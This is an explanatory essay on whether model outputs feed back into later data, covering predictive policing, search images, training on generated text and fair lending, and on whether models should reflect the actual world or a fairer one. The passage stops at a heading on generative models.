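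## Do a model's outputs change the world that later data describe?

A model's outputs can change the world that later data describe. When outputs influence the data that later models learn from, they create a feedback loop. Outputs may determine where people collect data, change what people believe, or become training data themselves. Researchers have better evidence for the separate steps of this loop than for the complete loop. People who want models to depict a fairer world often argue that biased outputs prolong inequality, while their opponents tend to doubt that outputs have much effect, so both arguments depend on how large the effect is.

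The strength of the loop matters as much as its existence. Let d be the distortion in one round of data, such as the number of percentage points by which police records overstate a neighbourhood's share of crime. A simple model of the next round is

next d = c + g × d

where c is the distortion that would arise without any feedback and g is the strength of the feedback. If g lies between 0 and 1, the distortion levels off at c/(1 − g). With c at 2 points, it settles at 4 points when g is 0.5 and at 20 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the distortion keeps growing until nearly all the records come from one place. A mildly negative g means that the outputs partly correct the error.

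### Police records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police then send patrols there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading American vendor, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a public health survey had estimated drug use independently of the police. The survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. If police had followed the algorithm throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

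The algorithm produced that result by copying a skew in the records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city then kept growing.

Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative records become unrepresentative if police find more crime in the places they patrol more. This is a good answer to the critics, but the 20% is still an assumption that only field data could check.

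Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics using an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B:

1. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, in A's colour or B's.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to that neighbourhood and put the ball back.
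3. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but the records start with 60 crimes from A and 40 from B because police used to patrol A more. On average, 60% of patrols then go to A and 60% of newly recorded crimes come from there, so the new records never correct the imbalance. In the earlier formula, c is 0 and g is 1. If the urn starts with only a few balls, chance can push A's long-run share almost anywhere.

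Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, B's share of new records is

0.11 × n_B / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

When the two have equal numbers of balls, B supplies 52.4% of new records, which matches its share of crime. But once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it supplies 54.8% of new records, and its share keeps growing as it gains more balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

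"Eventually" may mean a very long time. If the urn starts with 500 balls of each colour, a rough calculation suggests that B's share reaches 60% only after about 43,000 recorded crimes there, and 90% after trillions. A system that discards old records shifts much faster. In a simulation based on Oakland data, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day, all patrols ended up within 1,000 days in the busier of two neighbourhoods, whose true share of crime was 57%.

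Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reports match the true crime rates and carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 53.6% of patrols to B in the second example, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. The risk of a loop is therefore greatest for crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession.

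They correct for this by randomly discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, with a probability proportional to how often officers patrol the area. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and officers find a crime on one visit in ten in either place. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If each of A's crimes is discarded with a probability of 90% and each of B's with 10%, an average of 0.9 remain from each, which reflects the equal crime rates. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input this way, its simulated forecasts varied around the correct proportions instead of drifting away from them. The method assumes that a visit finds crime at the true local rate. If officers are quicker to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in another, discarding records at random won't remove that bias.

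### What happened when police used the software

A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no sign that PredPol's algorithm changed who was arrested. From November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of places to patrol. Chance determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst had drawn the map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, report that the ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but those places also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. (Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.)

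The trial didn't test the loop, however. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so any distortion that patrols added to the records could affect both kinds of map. In addition, the software forecast burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that software based on arrests or on offences where officers have more discretion might give worse results.

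*Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2021), comes closer to measuring the feedback. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction of over a million people changed the list of crimes that PredPol used to choose which small squares, called boxes, officers should patrol. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list without showing them to anyone, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones that they didn't.

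Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase because the average was also about 0.5. Both kinds of record went back into PredPol's forecasts. Patrols deterred thefts and robberies, which lowered the forecast risk in the targeted places, so g was negative for those crimes. The extra gunshot calls raised the forecast risk in the same places. Jabri concludes, in a 2023 version of the paper, that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses.

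The effects on arrests differed by race. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no matching fall for Black people. Weaker evidence pointed to additional traffic arrests of Black people. PredPol doesn't use arrest data, but the risk tools that courts use do, so patrols could distort the data used by a different model. Jabri had no record of where officers went and didn't follow the changes through successive rounds of forecasts.

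Other field evidence is thinner. In a Philadelphia trial described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), marked police cars reduced property crime by 31%, but that was only three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts and found persistent racial and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. Feedback could produce that pattern, but so could biased records or real differences in crime. Many early programmes have ended or changed, which makes a long-running loop harder to observe.

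It also matters what police would do without the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in traditional hot-spot policing too, where police concentrate on places with a lot of past crime. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period in most scenarios, but its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. A loop magnifies whatever imbalance is in the records, even if it isn't the one researchers expect.

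### What people believe after seeing biased outputs

Search engines and image generators may change what their users believe about who does which job. If those users then hire differently or publish different pictures, later data will change too, even though these systems don't control where anyone collects it.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested the first part of this chain. They showed 130 Americans sets of pictures presented as search results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as "peruker" (a wig maker). Some sets contained 90% men and others 50%, proportions taken from real Google searches for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality. Participants then said whether a peruker was more likely to be a man or a woman and chose between a male and a female candidate for the job.

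After seeing the balanced pictures, they thought a woman was more likely to be a peruker in 58% of cases, compared with 31% after the mostly male ones. They also chose the female candidate about 25 percentage points more often. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pictures in which 70% of the people were women led participants to expect women in the job. A third, with 128 people, produced similar results. These are large effects for a single viewing. But the participants knew almost nothing else about perukers, so they reasonably relied on the pictures. They also answered immediately after seeing them, and the hiring choices were hypothetical.

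Effects on beliefs about familiar jobs seem to be smaller. In a 2024 study of online images by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 people from a nationally representative American sample completed a Google search task. Some searched for images of 22 occupations each and others for text about them, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). On average, ratings in the image group were 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups. The effect was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

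This experiment repeated an earlier one by the same team, with similar results. Three days later, participants took a test of how quickly they associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the image group still showed a stronger association than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because researchers disagree about how reliable such tests are. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a study by Kay (2015) in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

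These figures give a rough estimate of the loop's strength. The images people found were 0.42 further from neutral than the text, and people's beliefs moved by 0.06, or one-seventh as much. Even if people's beliefs fully determined the next round of online images, g would be about 0.14, and an initial distortion of 2 points would settle at only 2.3. Years of exposure might have a larger effect than one session, but over those years people would also meet real doctors and engineers.

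*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a much stronger effect in an artificial task. Fifty people briefly looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. Another 50 people then did the task, and saw the network's answer each time after giving an initial answer of their own. The share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 50% before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, their judgements hardly changed.

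The original 3-point bias therefore grew to 15 points in the network and 11 in the people who used it. The researchers didn't train another network on the new answers, which might have increased the bias further. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers gave it almost perfectly accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, and it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. With random labels that leaned 3 points towards "sad", it answered "sad" every time, because the more common answer was the best guess available.

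Glickman and Sharot also tested a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. It depicted financial managers as White men in 85% of its pictures, although only 44% of American financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. At first, they chose the White man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. That share rose significantly among participants who then saw the generated pictures, but not among those who saw abstract patterns instead.

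Accurate outputs influence people too. When participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates towards its bias, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. So pictures that show a profession as evenly balanced could correct a mistaken belief or create one, depending on who actually does the job.

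None of these experiments followed people for longer than three days or observed real hiring decisions. The closest evidence at the scale of a society comes from comparing countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that Google showed more men for "person" in countries with greater gender inequality, first in 37 countries and then in 52. This suggests that search results reflect inequality, but it doesn't show that they increase it, because an unequal country would probably publish more pictures of men even if nobody used a search engine.

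### Models that learn from other models

A feedback loop can also occur without changing anyone's mind, if developers train new models on text or images that older models produced. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot simulated successive generations of such models and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. Choosing a representative mix of examples for training reduced the harm.

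*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) sets up a similar test for language models. The researchers have Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, generate artificial biographies at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely words. They then continue the model's training on those biographies and repeat the process with each new generation. They keep the model's design and training settings the same so that they can trace changes in bias to the data.

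Even a slight preference for the more common word compounds when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose that 25% of the engineers in human text are women, and that each model learns the proportions in its data perfectly but chooses "he" or "she" at a temperature of 0.9. Each generation then raises the odds of a woman to the power 1/0.9, so the share of women falls to 23% after one generation, 13% after five and 4% after ten.

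Chance can also remove a small group from the data. If a group makes up 1% of engineers and the next model learns from 100 generated examples of engineers, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the group, in which case later models can't learn about it from those data.

Both calculations assume that no fresh human data enter the loop. If half of each generation's examples come from human text in which 25% of engineers are women, the share settles at about 23% instead of falling towards zero. Developers may also filter or rebalance generated text before training on it. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, but that total doesn't show how many will end up in later training data. The loop also won't always favour men. Recent assistants often write stories with a higher proportion of women than the workforce has, and a model trained on those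 stories could inherit that pattern.

### When a correction makes later data worse

If a model's outputs affect the world, so do corrections to the model, and not always in the way their designers intend. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied this in lending. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so lending to more members of a disadvantaged group can lower the group's average score if too many of the additional borrowers default.

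Suppose that repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is a person's chance of repaying, a loan changes their score on average by

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank has a different threshold. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when p is above 80%.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from group B. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 40 have a 50% chance and 20 have a 30% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first and earns 1 unit of profit on each repaid loan.

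| Loans to group B | Average score change for all 100 applicants | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the most profitable number | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40, the best number for B's scores | +14.3 | 5 |
| 80, if the bank lends to 80% of group A | −0.8 | −55 |

If the bank lent to 80% of group A, statistical parity would require the third policy. That policy would lower B's scores slightly, leaving them much lower than under either of the other policies. The next model would learn from records that show more defaults in B. Those records would be accurate, but the lending policy would have helped cause the defaults.

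Liu and colleagues prove that common fairness constraints can lower a group's scores in cases where maximising profit would not. But maximising profit also improves B's scores less than another policy could. They describe an alternative, corresponding to the second row, that aims directly at improving those scores. Under this policy, the bank gives up some profit to lend to more people in B, but doesn't lend to those who are unlikely to benefit.

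The result depends on whether the estimated chances of repayment are right. If biased records give 40 applicants an estimated 50% chance of repaying when their true chance is 80%, lending to 80 people in B would raise the average score by 26 points. Liu and colleagues likewise find that measurement error widens the range of conditions in which fairness constraints help.

They also assume that being refused a loan leaves a person's score unchanged on average. They accept that a wrongful refusal may do lasting damage in other settings, which would strengthen the case for selecting more people. For example, a qualified applicant whom employers keep rejecting may lose skills and references.

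This result is theoretical and covers a single round of lending, so it doesn't show how often fairness constraints have harmed borrowers in practice. A lender could check for such harm by making a limited number of loans to people just below its usual cut-off and tracking their credit scores.

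## Should a model reflect the world as it is or a fairer one?

The dispute is about historical bias, where accurate records describe an unjust pattern. Almost everyone involved wants inaccurate records corrected.

In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) use cameras and people to illustrate the choice. We expect a camera to be descriptively accurate, meaning that it shows what is there. They imagine a camera called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable, which makes it useless for identifying a robber. We expect people to be normatively correct, meaning that they behave as they should, so we don't excuse a sexist remark because many others talk the same way. The question is which models should work like cameras and which like people. Deery and Bailey think the two standards conflict only when an output is biased because it is accurate. Correcting a biased output that is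 inaccurate anyway destroys no accurate information.

### The case for reflecting the world

Good decisions depend on accurate predictions, and an inaccurate one can hurt the person it was meant to help, as when a bank lends to someone who is unlikely to repay.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) describes a case in which nobody has any reason to want a less accurate model. Some children are born with a painful disorder that shortens their lives. It is more common in one group, whose members live near polluting factories because discrimination has kept them poor. Treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines. Suppose the disorder affects 10 in every 1,000 pregnancies in this group and 5 in every 1,000 in the other. A perfect test would send twice the share of the first group for treatment. To equalise treatment rates,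 doctors would have to leave five ill children per 1,000 pregnancies untreated in the first group, or give migraines to five healthy children per 1,000 in the second.

A correct prediction rarely gives everyone the outcome they want. An applicant who would do a job slightly worse than a rival still wants the job. The need for accurate predictions is a good reason not to distort them, but it doesn't show that decisions should simply follow them. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, cites an argument by Kleinberg and others that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the most accurate predictions and change how it uses them. It might set a different cut-off for each group, for instance.

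Accuracy also matters to people who use a model to learn about the world. Someone who searches for pictures of chief executives and sees many women may conclude that companies have become more equal than they are. Users complained for a similar reason when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from the 1940s.

Whether an output misleads depends on what the user takes it to mean. A user who asks what share of chief executives are women needs the true figure, but a single picture of an engineer can't show proportions. A model can also mislead by following a general pattern. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and when Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to put a Turkish passage about John's brother, a nurse, into English, it produced "She is a nurse." The pronoun matched how people usually write about nurses but was wrong for John's brother. Leaving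 a model uncorrected doesn't guarantee accurate proportions either. In Stable Diffusion's images, for example, the share of financial managers who were men was far higher than in reality.

A different objection is that nobody has the authority to choose the ideal. In 2021, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg criticised *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Bender, Gebru and others on the risks of large language models. According to Deery and Bailey, he thought the paper assumed that a good model reflects the world as Bender and her co-authors believe it should be. He considered it at least as valid for a model to reflect language as people use it, and wanted the paper to acknowledge that people legitimately disagree about the ideal. The objection is stronger when one company's model serves people in many countries who had no say in its design.

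One reply is that leaving a pattern alone is also a choice by the company, and nobody authorised that choice either. The phrase "language as people use it" is also ambiguous. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that web text over-represents some people and leaves out many others, so a model trained on it may not reflect how people in general write.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Anyone can check a reference distribution, such as census shares, against better evidence. That check doesn't work for a target distribution, because it is a decision about what the outputs ought to be, so the people who choose it need some other justification. At a minimum, they should say what they chose and why, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) found that moral assumptions often remain implicit both in work on AI fairness and in the law.

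Some people would rather change an unjust world directly. If few women run companies, fairer hiring and better childcare would address the causes, while correcting image search results would change only the pictures. Deery and Bailey observe that if more programmers were women, people would eventually write about programmers differently. An accurate model would then need no correction.

But a developer can correct a model while other people work on the causes, and the people a model turns down can't wait for social reform. Jobs, loans and university places are also part of the world, so an employer that changes whom it hires changes the world directly. This argument is much stronger for models that decide who gets something than for models that draw pictures.

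Deery and Bailey argue for leaving some models uncorrected because they can reveal injustice. In 2016, Bolukbasi and others tested word embeddings, which represent words as points in a space according to how people use them. When they used the embeddings to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the result was "homemaker". Results like this are evidence of how people write about women, and a developer who removes the association also removes the evidence. Google may likewise have made a real disparity harder to notice when it showed more women in its results for "CEO", though Deery and Bailey don't conclude that it was wrong to do so.

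The evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics of the analogy test have pointed out that the software often can't return any word from the question, so it could not have answered "man is to computer programmer as woman is to computer programmer". Deery and Bailey also doubt that search results were accurate to begin with, because Google's design choices and skilled outsiders both influence them. Labour statistics are a better source than search results for the share of women among chief executives.

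Developers can also keep an uncorrected model for researchers and correct only what other users see. Deery and Bailey generally prefer to correct outputs, partly because attempts to remove bias from inside a model may only hide it. Keeping an uncorrected model preserves the original results for researchers, but not for members of the public who would have learned something from them.

### The case for aiming at a fairer world

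In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a decision-maker who uses accurate data can become involved in someone else's wrongdoing. In her account, an action compounds an injustice if the person acting takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for the action, and the action leaves the victim worse off.

Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer. A woman whose partner has abused her is more likely to die in the coming year, so an accurate premium is higher for her than for other women. If the insurer charges it, the abuse harms her financially as well as putting her in danger. Hellman makes the same argument about an employer that turns away an applicant whose skills are poor because the state unjustly underfunded her school. Although the employer didn't cause the injustice, it chose its hiring criteria knowing that such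 injustice exists.

Hellman thinks a decision-maker should treat compounding an injustice as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. An insurer that charged abused women the normal rate might lose customers to cheaper competitors, so a law that applies to every insurer may be necessary. In hiring and lending, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard.

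She also doubts that more data would avoid the problem. A man's salary may be low because employers discriminated against him. A lender that wants to avoid compounding this injustice might replace salary with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may also have damaged his credit and his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. A model can find predictors that injustice has affected less, but usually only if its developers design it to do so.

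A lender rarely knows why a particular applicant is poor. Hellman responds that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to compound an injustice is stronger when injustice is a more likely cause of the applicant's poverty.

Eidelson shares Hellman's worry about accurate predictions but rejects her explanation. If a parole board denies a man early release because he was abused as a child, which predicts reoffending, it does seem to use the abuse against him. But if the board uses a personality test for violent tendencies, and he does badly on it because of the abuse, Eidelson sees no special wrong. The board would owe the same to anyone else who was equally badly off, equally dangerous and no more to blame for it. Eidelson thinks Hellman's examples trouble us for other reasons: they place a further burden on people who are already badly off, and an insurer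 that treats abuse as just another number may seem to accept the abuse. Hellman's account also misses some cases. An unnecessary height requirement can exclude most women from a job, although no past injustice made women shorter.

Eidelson objects instead to what he calls patterned inequality, in which disadvantage follows a visible trait such as race or sex. He thinks this does more damage than the same amount of inequality spread at random, because it can sustain itself:

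1. Employers notice that a group has fewer skills on average, and use membership of the group as a shortcut for judging individuals.
2. Members of the group expect to be turned down, so they have less reason to invest in skills.
3. The difference in skills grows, and the shortcut becomes more accurate.

On this account, what matters is whether a decision will make the pattern better or worse, regardless of whether the original gap came from injustice or chance.

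Even a model that perfectly predicted performance could keep such a pattern going, and Eidelson explains why real models tend to be worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. The bank can see only whether each person has a strong credit record. In both groups, 80% of people with strong records would repay, and 30% of those with weak ones, so 60 people in A and 20 in B must have strong records. If the bank lends to everyone with a strong record, B receives 25% of the loans, although it contains 40% of the people who would repay. The records are accurate, and a given record implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. The extra gap arises because people in B who would repay are more likely to have weak records than those in A.

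Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. His account is easier to apply, because a lender can check whether a policy narrows a gap but can seldom trace the causes of one person's poverty. However, it doesn't capture the sense that the insurer owes something to the abused woman herself, whatever happens to women in general. His account also makes the case for correction depend on results. Eidelson accepts that if a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the original criteria might be better, even if they left a larger racial gap in lending.

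Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, criticise the tests used to judge fairness. They begin with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It matched grades at each school to the school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could not get the grade she deserved. Students who were poor or from ethnic minorities were more likely to lose out. The algorithm worked as designed if judged by how well it reproduced past patterns. After a public outcry, students got the higher grades their teachers had predicted, but this did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

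Wachter and her co-authors divide fairness tests into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming". A bias-preserving test measures a model against recorded outcomes, so a model that copies them exactly will pass. Equal opportunity is an example if the labels are past decisions, which is why the model that copied the managers could pass it. Hellström and colleagues similarly argue that passing such a test shows only that a model is no more and no less biased than the records. A perfect copy can fail a bias-transforming test, such as statistical parity, which forces the employer to notice the gap and either justify it or reduce it. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming tests because they think European non-discrimination law is meant to change society as well as to stop new discrimination.

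A "bias preserving" test doesn't always preserve bias when developers use it to train a model. Blum and Stangl proved that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best rule from biased labels if the labeling errors are random and not too severe. The label also matters. If a hospital model predicts illness as measured by blood tests, its standard is patients' health rather than a past decision. And few people would want equal predictions across groups in every case. Hellström and colleagues doubt that anyone should apply statistical parity to arrests for violent crime, in which men are heavily over-represented.

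Another argument is that models help shape the world they describe. Deery and Bailey point out, for example, that a model can spread sexist ideas to many readers who never saw the text it learned from. The evidence on police patrols and image searches suggests that these effects are much stronger in some systems than in others.

Even where a model's outputs strongly influence the world, that influence is a reason for developers to study the effects but isn't enough to determine which outputs to choose. A developer who wants to improve the world by correcting a model needs evidence that the correction will do so.

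### Different answers for different uses

Hellström and his co-authors argue that both sides can be right, because the answer depends on what the model is for. Suppose that a bank treats some applicants unfairly, and two people start from the same files. One wants to predict whether the bank will approve an application, and needs a model that reproduces the unfairness because otherwise its predictions will be wrong. The other is building a system to advise the bank, and should detect the unfairness and remove it.

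Deery and Bailey apply the same idea to language, where systems differ in how many outputs are acceptable. Speech recognition leaves no room for correction. If a politician makes a sexist remark, live captions have to include it, or viewers who rely on them can't hold the politician to account. A translation allows a choice of words but must keep the meaning. A photograph of a woman kitesurfing has many accurate captions, so a developer can rule out a demeaning one without losing accuracy. A chatbot that gives its own opinion on how wives should behave has the most room, although it should still answer truthfully if asked what Aristotle thought.

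The weakness of this approach is that people can use a model built for forecasting to give advice. A broker might consult a forecast of the bank's decisions, see that it will probably reject a woman, and advise her not to apply. The forecast then contributes to the unfair treatment. If a model is meant to give advice, its developers still have to decide what good advice would be.

Hertweck and colleagues examine this question for statistical parity. Friedler and others had tied parity to the worldview that groups are equal and the records exaggerate their differences. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, potential, which is what people could become before upbringing, schooling and luck affect them. They call the influences that turn potential into actual ability "life's bias". Because of these influences, groups with equal potential may develop really unequal abilities, and accurate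 records will show the difference.

They illustrate this with a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which records show that women repay less often than men. One possible reason is that lenders let men pay late without marking it against them, which is a measurement error. Another is that more women raise children alone and have less money to spare, which is a real difference in ability to repay. Women chose neither the lenders' habits nor the social arrangements that leave so many of them with the children. If a lender should correct for the measurement error because women aren't responsible for it, the same reasoning seems to apply to the real difference. This suggests a rule:

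use statistical parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either the measurement is biased or life's bias is unjust.

The word "unjust" matters because not every inequality is unjust. Luck egalitarians, who object to any inequality for which people aren't responsible, would apply the rule widely. The philosopher John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from natural talent and effort, provided that social class doesn't influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Some philosophers think parents who read their children bedtime stories do nothing unjust, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures. Two lenders could therefore agree on every fact about their applicants and still disagree about whether the rule applies.

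Hertweck and her co-authors then show that the rule fails. In the case of the congenital disorder, the groups have equal potential and the cause of the difference is plainly unjust, yet parity would only do harm. In their opposite example, drones can rescue people from a flood more easily in a crowded city than in the suburbs, where most members of one group live by choice. Nobody has treated that group unjustly, but the researchers think its members still deserve a similar chance of rescue.

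The flood example is less convincing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 people are stranded in the city and 100 in the suburbs, and there are 90 drones. Each drone saves someone half the time in the city and one time in 20 in the suburbs. Sending them all to the city saves 45 people on average. Giving everyone an equal chance means sending 60 drones to the suburbs, which saves only 18 on average. Hertweck and her co-authors admit that this example is less robust than the other and would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. Still, the two examples together support their conclusion that the cause of an inequality isn't enough to decide whether a model should reflect it. A developer also has to consider how much each person gains or loses from a prediction.

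### Do data ever simply mirror the world?

Some people reject the choice between the actual world and a fairer one, because data never simply mirror the world and someone always decides what to record. Hellström and colleagues call the effect of these decisions specification bias. For example, a bank's developers choose which facts about applicants to include, where "low income" ends and "medium income" begins, and what the model should predict. They may even invent the target, as with "creditworthiness". Some specification bias is unavoidable, because avoiding it entirely would mean recording everything.

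Even photographs depend on such decisions. Deery and Bailey discuss research on early Kodak colour film, for which technicians matched skin tones to a picture of a white model. Darker skin came out badly. Kodak could have designed film sensitive to a wider range of tones, but its developers ignored the differences or assumed they didn't matter.

This view is right that "reflect the world" is an incomplete instruction, because anyone who wants an accurate model has to specify what it should be accurate about. For example, word embeddings that place "woman" near "homemaker" accurately reflect how people use the words, but not what the words mean.

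It doesn't follow that all data are equally good. The complaint about Kodak's film makes sense only if some films show people's faces better than others. Deery and Bailey separate accuracy from salience, which is how much a fact matters for some purpose. A family photograph taken outside a house may show smiling faces and a hole in the gutter. The smiles matter for a holiday card, and the hole matters to a builder. But the hole is there in either case, so whether the picture shows it accurately doesn't depend on what the picture is for.

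A lender has to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default, and no fact about the world determines whether the answer should be 30 days or 90. Once the lender has decided, each entry is either correct or incorrect. If staff apply a 30-day limit to women and quietly ignore it for men, the files are wrong by the lender's own standard. Some choices about what to record also suit a given purpose better than others, as Obermeyer's team showed when they compared medical costs with illness as ways to find patients who needed help.

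The distinction is harder to draw for categories that depend heavily on convention. People often disagree when they label the race of strangers in photographs, and there may be no further fact to show who is right. But without any way to tell better measurement from worse, nobody could say that the managers in the hiring example had misjudged group B.

### One loan model, four answers

A lending case with invented numbers shows where these views lead to different actions. A bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

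| True chance of repaying | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 40 |
| 75% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

As in Binns's example, the women's recorded repayment rates are lower for two reasons. More of the women are raising children alone, which makes it harder for them to repay. Staff also used to let men pay late but recorded women's late payments as defaults, so even the safest women appear in the files to repay only 75% of the time. As in the earlier lending example, a loan makes money only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, and on average it improves the borrower's credit score if the chance is above about 67%.

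If the bank trains a model on the uncorrected files, and the features reveal each applicant's sex, the model will approve 70 men and no women. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Policy | Loans to men | Loans to women | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Correct the records and follow the true chances | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Also lend to women whose scores should improve | 70 | 60 | 50 |
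| Lend to women at the same rate as men | 70 | 70 | 35 |

People who want models to reflect the world would correct the late-payment records and stop at 40 women. They would leave the burden of single parenthood to governments and employers, who can address it. Correcting the records makes the biggest difference in the table, and people on the other side would support it too.

Those who want a fairer result would approve more applicants, but they disagree about which ones. Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to approve the 20 women with a 75% chance if injustice explains why they fall short. Approving them costs the bank 5 units and raises the women's scores by about 19 points on average. Her principle covers the ten men with the same chance only if injustice also explains their position, whereas a general concern for people who are badly off would cover everyone in that row.

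To reach statistical parity at the men's rate, the bank would have to lend to ten more women, each with an even chance of defaulting. Their scores would fall by 37.5 points on average. Eidelson's argument therefore probably favours stopping at 60 women, because loans that leave women worse off don't improve the pattern. A bank that cared only about passing the parity test could lend to 60 men and 60 women. It would keep a profit of 45, but refusing ten men who would probably have repaid would not benefit any woman.

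Some people think the answer depends on how the model will be used, and the bank's files have more than one legitimate use. In their view, a regulator investigating the bank needs a model that copies the uncorrected files, because it shows how the bank has treated women. The bank's accountants need applicants' true chances of repayment to estimate losses, whichever applicants the bank approves. Only the system that advises loan officers requires a judgment about fairness. Hertweck and her co-authors would have its designers ask whether the women's difficulties are unjust and what a loan would do for each applicant.

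People who emphasise that someone chose what to record would question the table itself. Its chances of repayment are for loans on the bank's standard terms, which penalise anyone who misses a month. Suppose borrowers could skip two payments a year, and this raised the 75% chance to 85% for both men and women. The bank could then lend to 80 men and 60 women and earn 62.5 units, before counting the cost of the skipped payments. The bank could not learn this by correcting its old data, because it has never offered such a loan. It would have to offer the new terms to some applicants and see how many repaid.

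## Whom should a generative model depict when the request does not say?

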